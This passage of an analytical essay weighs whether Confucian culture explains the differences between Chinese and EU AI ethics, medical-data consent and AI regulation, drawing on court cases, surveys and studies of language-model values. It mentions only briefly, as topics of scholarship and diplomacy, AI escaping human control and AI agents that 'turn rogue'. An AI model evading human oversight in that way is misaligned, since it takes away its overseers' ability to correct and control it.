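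Roberts and colleagues reject the scheme, but first they set out the case for it. Chinese health policy puts the health of the population first, and in a 2016 notice the government called medical data a national resource. China had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.4 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Better diagnostic software could do a great deal of good in a village with hardly any doctors.

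Roberts and colleagues add an argument from the "duty of easy rescue", the principle that people ought to help others when they can do so at little risk to themselves. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Sharing a blood test looks similar if the data are secure, because it burdens the villager very little and may help a stranger. They offer this as a way of seeing the matter from a Chinese perspective, though the principle comes from Western moral philosophy, not from Confucius.

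However, the argument doesn't show that data can be collected without asking. The villager's duty gives her a good reason to agree when a nurse asks for her data, but the nurse may still have to ask. Asking would have been easy, since the villager was already there in person. The risk to her is also small only if the data stay where they are, which is doubtful in a country where 85 percent of people in a survey had experienced a leak.

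Roberts and colleagues answer the defence differently. They accept that an ethical approach has to balance individual and social needs, but they think it is easier to correct rules that favour the individual too much, because individuals can agree to share. Rules that consider only society override people's rights too easily, and that mistake is hard to correct.

This argument is persuasive about the data. A villager who was never asked can still consent next year, but she can't easily take her blood test back out of a model that WeDoctor has already trained. The argument understates the harm caution can do, though. If too few people agree to share, the software stays worse for longer, and a patient's death from something it would have caught can't be undone either. The argument supports asking people first, or at least letting them refuse, more clearly than it supports leaving the data unused.

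Today the same scheme would probably break Chinese law. The Personal Information Protection Law classes health data as sensitive, so WeDoctor would need a specific purpose and the villager's separate consent. The law does not cover properly anonymised data, and Roberts and colleagues say the scheme involved anonymisation, but data that reach the company with an identification number attached are not anonymous. A local government might argue that it needs no consent for the check-ups because they are part of its statutory duties, but that argument would be harder to make for training a company's products.

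Europe has meanwhile moved in the other direction. In their 2020 article, Roberts and colleagues saw a stark contrast with European and American practice, which in their view put individual autonomy and privacy before social welfare. The contrast over medical consent is now the most outdated of the article's findings. The EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, will let researchers and companies apply for permits to use patients' records, including to train AI, unless the patients opt out. The EU has added safeguards that the villagers never had, but it has accepted that a health system may use people's records for the common good without first asking each of them.

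### Universal rights and the later comparison

Roberts and colleagues end by asking readers to understand China's approach from the inside and then evaluate it by standards they call "universal" and "universally accepted and cherished", such as the nature and scope of human rights.

These are separate claims, and the second is false. A standard can apply to everyone without everyone accepting it, and governments have openly disagreed about the scope of human rights, as the Chinese delegation did at Vienna in 1993. Roberts and colleagues cite Joseph Chan's essay on Confucianism and human rights to support their view. But Chan defends rights as a fallback, and his argument doesn't settle how far they extend. Someone who accepts a right to privacy may still think a village's need for a diagnosis outweighs it.

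*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that genuine concern for AI ethics exists in China alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Critics can judge these practices by Chinese law, even without universal agreement on privacy. Article 34 of the Personal Information Protection Law limits state bodies' handling of personal information to what their duties require. Critics can ask whether an app that tracks Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, meets that standard. The question doesn't rely on a Western premise, but critics still lack a court that would answer it independently.

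The same team later made the comparison it had put aside. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021; published in *The Information Society* in 2023) compares the aims of the two AI strategies, how each side promotes AI, and who is meant to benefit. The paper describes China's strategy as primarily about innovation, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", the government's slogan for spreading wealth more evenly, and the EU's as promoting ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights.

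This contrast between the two governments' stated goals is more precise than one between community and individual. A government can pursue growth and redistribution for reasons that have nothing to do with Confucianism. The contrast also allows for overlap, since the EU wants innovation too and China now has a privacy law.

Roberts and colleagues argue that each side could learn from the other, and they make recommendations to policymakers in both. In the medical case, Europe might adopt China's ambition to get diagnostic software quickly to places with few doctors, and China might adopt a data protection authority like Europe's, which is independent of the government and can order it to stop. Such an authority would be much harder to copy, because the Party would have to accept one it does not control.

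## Is Confucian culture the reason for the differences?

Confucian culture probably explains little of the gap in legal protection between China and Europe. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan share much of the same heritage, yet people there can challenge their governments in independent courts. Culture may explain more of the difference in what people want from AI, but the evidence on that is limited and only partly fits the theory.

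### The case for culture

The cultural explanation is that countries differ over AI because they inherited different traditions, which can shape policy even if officials don't consult the *Analects* when they draft rules. On this account, children in Confucian societies learn at home and at school that duties to family and group come first. Some of them later write AI policy, and this ranking of values seems obvious to them and to most of the public.

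A government can also revive a tradition on purpose. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) calls China's mainstream political culture "Confucian Communism" because the system is officially Marxist but increasingly draws on Confucian values for legitimacy. If that is right, the Party would be one of the routes by which Confucian ethics reaches the law, so Party policy and Confucian ethics are not simply competing explanations.

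Bell argues that Confucians and communists both want to free people from material necessity, Confucians so that people can enjoy humane and harmonious relationships, and communists so that they can do creative work. Both would therefore welcome self-driving cars, where a family can talk or a passenger can paint. Both would also accept robot carers, though a Confucian might want them to be ugly so that old people don't grow attached to them. AI teachers are second best, for places without human ones, because a Confucian teacher also sets an example and eats, drinks and sings with the students after class.

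These are proposals to designers, and Bell gives no example of a ministry or company that has followed them. The essay also leaves out privacy and rights, where writers usually draw the sharpest contrast with Europe. A government that uses a tradition to legitimize itself can choose which parts to use. It can quote Confucius on harmony and leave out the minister who tells the ruler that his plan is flawed. In that case the Party's interests explain the policy, even if its wording is Confucian.

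In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute China Center, gives two cultural explanations for China's relative calm about powerful AI, besides the modest place its traditions give to humans. One is the *I Ching*, an ancient classic that treats constant change as the normal state of the world. The other is Daoist stories, which are full of immortals, so a superhuman machine would be just one more super-being. But Song also reports that the habit of placing humans above nature is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so industrialisation seems to have influenced this attitude more than Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism combined.

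Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers, like many Western commentators, fear that AI will diminish human autonomy and free will. Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, mainly because they see robots that care for the old as a threat to the family. The shared fear about autonomy fits poorly with the standard contrast, which treats autonomy as a Western concern.

### Other explanations

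The largest difference is that China has no independent court that can stop the state from collecting data. One-party rule explains this without reference to Confucian culture, and industrial strategy explains much of the remaining difference. Jiang's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, summarises work by Roberts and colleagues on how the Chinese and EU AI strategies began. China's effort took off after AlphaGo beat champion Go players in 2016 and 2017, and it aimed at economic and defence advantages. The EU's strategy began as a response to the spread of AI and the harm it might do. Military decisions belong to the EU's member states, so an EU strategy could hardly have put defence first, whatever Europeans believed about the individual.

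A country's stage of development matters too. A country with few doctors gains more from releasing imperfect diagnostic software quickly than a country with many. If this drives Chinese priorities, they should shift as the country gets richer, even though the Confucian classics stay the same. The rise in concern about privacy since the 1980s fits that prediction, but the spread of Western ideas over the same years could also explain it.

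Some of the contrast comes from the kind of document compared. Fung and Etienne compare a short statement of principles with long guidelines that include a checklist for developers. In any country, such a statement tends to sound more aspirational than a checklist. The contrast is smaller between laws, such as the two data protection statutes.

Even if Chinese tradition explains the differences, the tradition responsible might be Legalism rather than Confucianism. The Legalists, ancient rivals of the Confucians, wanted rulers to govern through strict laws and punishments. In *The Confucian Counsellor*, Dellios and Ferguson argue that AI "with Legalist characteristics" has been gaining ground as a way to control society and "harmonize" it artificially, and they propose Confucian values as the remedy. A surveillance state can use the word "harmony" without being Confucian. But a resemblance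 to Legalism doesn't show that Legalism is the cause, since East Germany also watched its citizens closely and had no Legalist tradition.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

If a Confucian heritage made people or governments indifferent to individual rights, it should have done so in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well. In 2005 the constitutional courts of South Korea and Taiwan each ruled on whether the government could demand fingerprints for identity cards. The Korean court allowed it, while the Taiwanese court struck the requirement down as a violation of privacy. Their shared heritage didn't determine how the courts ruled, and both courts had the power to block the government.

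A later case in Taiwan resembles that of the village check-ups in China. Taiwan's national health insurer had let researchers use patients' records without giving patients a way to refuse. In 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law had to let people opt out of uses beyond the original purpose, and gave the legislature three years to amend it. Chinese villagers had no such court to turn to when their blood tests were used to train a company's software.

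History helps to separate the effects of culture from those of institutions. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and South Korea's Constitutional Court opened only in 1988, after the end of military rule. These reforms changed who could overrule the government, while both countries' Confucian heritage stayed the same.

South Korea and Japan also regulate AI differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts binding duties on companies whose AI significantly affects people's lives or rights. Japan's 2025 AI law mostly promotes the technology and contains no penalties. The Japanese law resembles the encouraging style that Fung and Etienne trace to Confucius, but the United States, which has no Confucian past, has no comprehensive federal AI law. Fung and Etienne also report low trust in government in Japan, which doesn't fit their theory.

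These three cases show that a Confucian heritage is compatible with enforceable rights, but they don't show whether democracy, wealth or Western influence did most to bring those rights about. All three societies are richer than China. Japan's traditions also include Shinto and Buddhism, and American occupiers drafted its constitution. Culture could still shape smaller matters, such as how much say a family expects in a patient's treatment.

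### Misunderstandings and excuses

Some of the apparent conflict may not exist. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, which drew on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between East and West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. For example, China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, and financial institutions gave out most of the scores, but Western writers described it as a single score for 1.4 billion people. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China often treated the United States as representative of the whole West, and so missed how much it differs from Europe on privacy.

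Language makes misunderstandings worse, because Chinese researchers usually read English but few Western researchers read Chinese. For example, a book on AI strategy from Tencent's research institute contains a long analysis of ethics but received little attention in English. Even with better translation, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect deep disagreements to remain over how the individual, society and the state should relate.

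ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. The philosopher Charles Taylor gives the example of Buddhists and Western liberals, who support the same human rights on the basis of very different views of humanity's place in the cosmos. Similarly, a defender of rights and a Confucian would both take down Mrs Lin's hidden camera, but for different reasons.

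The paper's example from diplomacy, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is less encouraging. The paper cites it as an agreement that didn't need shared foundations. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined, and states with different philosophies can agree easily enough when they give up little by doing so.

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher at Hong Kong Baptist University, objected in 2009 that norms which everyone can accept for their own reasons may become too thin to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm with several justifications is sturdier than a norm with one. This answer works for a norm with definite content, such as "don't film people at home without asking", but works badly for "AI should be fair", since each side can agree to it and then decide for itself what fairness means.

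Wong's later paper, *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), warns of the opposite danger, that people make too much of cultural difference. Wong argues that malign actors can use culture to justify ignoring important values. They may claim that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good. This danger predates AI, and *A Culture of Human Rights in East Asia* (Le, 2012) gives an example. It describes how the Chinese government cracked down on free speech during the Arab Spring and has persistently defended such violations by asserting that Asian cultures don't support every right in the Universal Declaration.

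A claim about culture is more credible when it comes from people whose rights are at stake and who are free to deny it. Robin Li's claim about privacy is weak evidence because his company, Baidu, collected the data.

Wong still thinks AI governance should take culture into account. A human rights approach is meant to provide one enforceable standard for everyone, but Wong argues that its supporters have neglected the cultural values it needs. A theory of universal rights is philosophically incomplete if it doesn't explain what role culture plays, even if the answer is none. The approach also may not transfer easily to non-Western countries. A government can more easily dismiss a privacy rule as foreign if nobody has explained the rule in terms that local people use. Wong's *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025) returns to these limits and still treats several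 of the questions as open.

Wong (2025), in *Confucian 'Trustworthy AI'*, draws on Confucian accounts of trust to offer an alternative to the way policymakers talk about "trustworthy AI", as if trust meant the same thing everywhere. This proposal doesn't depend on whether Confucian culture explains the differences. An engineer in Lyon could adopt a Confucian idea of trust on its merits, even if no Chinese ministry had ever acted on it.

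### What scholars, users and language models favour

In a thesis, Jiang tested the contrast on academic articles about AI ethics published between 2015 and 2024. The sample included 844 Chinese-language articles by scholars at Chinese institutions and 598 English-language articles by scholars in the EU. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each article discussed each of 29 topics.

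Autonomy and privacy were leading concerns in both regions. Chinese scholars wrote more about security and about AI escaping human control, while European scholars wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Chinese interest in privacy, fairness and transparency grew after 2019. The phrase "human rights" was still less common, which Jiang thinks may reflect political sensitivity.

The method measures what scholars write about, not what they think of it. An article arguing that privacy should give way to security counts as an article on privacy. Jiang checked the model against 78 articles sorted by hand, and it did worst on Chinese articles published since 2020, which make up 693 of the 844. The European trend is also uncertain, because only 23 of the European articles date from before 2020.

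Jiang's Confucian explanations are weaker than the counts. The thesis uses Confucianism to explain the Chinese interest in security and, in part, Chinese scholars' concern for the public and their growing attention to rights. An explanation that fits so many different results is hard to test. Jiang also found that Chinese scholars favoured legislation more than Europeans did, and attributed this to faith in a virtuous government. But in *Analects* 2.3 Confucius says that people governed by laws and punishments learn to evade them and that virtue and ritual work better, so a preference for legislation seems closer to Legalism.

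The best evidence about ordinary users comes from *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 829 people, 205 of them in China and the rest in the United States, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined seeing a doctor, applying for a loan or taking a course, and chose eleven times between two AI systems. Each system had four ethical features, drawn from the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight people gave each principle.

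Privacy had a weight of 0.076 in China, compared with 0.229 in Germany and 0.372 in Australia. Freedom and autonomy also had less weight in China than in the sample as a whole, although their weight was close to zero in Germany too. These results support the standard view that individual rights matter less in China. They don't support the view that community matters more there, since solidarity, the principle nearest to a concern for community, had a weight close to zero in all four countries. Chinese participants valued justice and fairness most, followed by transparency.

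The low figure for privacy among Chinese participants may partly reflect indifference to the whole list of principles. They responded less to most of them and were the most likely to belong to a group that hardly reacted to any principle except responsibility. Privacy also ranked fifth in China, compared with first in the full sample. General indifference would not explain that drop, but the margins are small.

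Carroll and colleagues recruited the Chinese participants through a different paid platform than the other participants, and two-thirds of them were under 35, so the Chinese sample doesn't represent the country. The experiment was about consumer products and didn't measure how people feel when the state holds their data. It also included nobody from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so it can't separate the effect of a Confucian upbringing from that of living in the People's Republic.

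A third kind of evidence comes from language models. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* that both Chinese and Western models favour the community over the individual, and infer "deeply embedded collectivist orientations". The data come from an earlier experiment, in which Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024, *Right vs. Right*) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between two good values and asked about each dilemma in four different ways. The models that answered consistently enough to analyse chose the community over the individual 72 percent of the time when the two conflicted.

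Only two of the eleven models left in that analysis were Chinese, and two American models had written all the dilemmas. Liu and colleagues also describe the preference for the community as the most rigid of the four that Yuan and colleagues measured, but the original figures don't support this. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 percent of the time and the long term over the short term 84 percent of the time. The experiment shows that American models from 2024 could favour the community even though they weren't developed in a Confucian culture, but it can't show what American or Chinese people favour.

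### Confucius in public argument in 2026

The contrast has also become part of diplomacy. In September 2026, hundreds of guests met in Qufu, near the reputed birthplace of Confucius, for the Nishan Forum on World Civilizations, where AI was a recurring subject. *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presents the tradition as a guide for the world. Dimitra Amarantidou, a scholar it quotes who works at an institute for Confucian studies in Shandong, was more careful. She said that Confucius "cannot answer the question of how to regulate AI agents" that turn rogue, though he can help people ask what it means to be human.

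Writers abroad have used the forum to explain Chinese policy. In *Сойтись ли Востоку и Западу*, a Kazakhstani newspaper article, Andrei Zhdanov (2026) says Xi Jinping publicly called for mandatory human control of AI at least three times in three months, and suggests that the forum helps to explain his persistence. The forum may explain how Xi's officials present the policy at home. But the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, published in 2019, also put human agency and oversight first, and the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to oppose uncontrolled machines because it allows no rival centre of power.

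Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the committee behind China's 2019 governance principles, also spoke in Qufu. According to *现代化变局中，不同文明何以安身、立命、共荣？* (Shi, Li and Zhou, 2026), a report for the state-run China News Service, he listed a technological and cultural gap between countries of the North and the South among the obstacles to global AI governance, but no cultural gap between East and West. The other obstacles he named were fragmented institutions, technological rivalry between the great powers, and incompatible safety standards.
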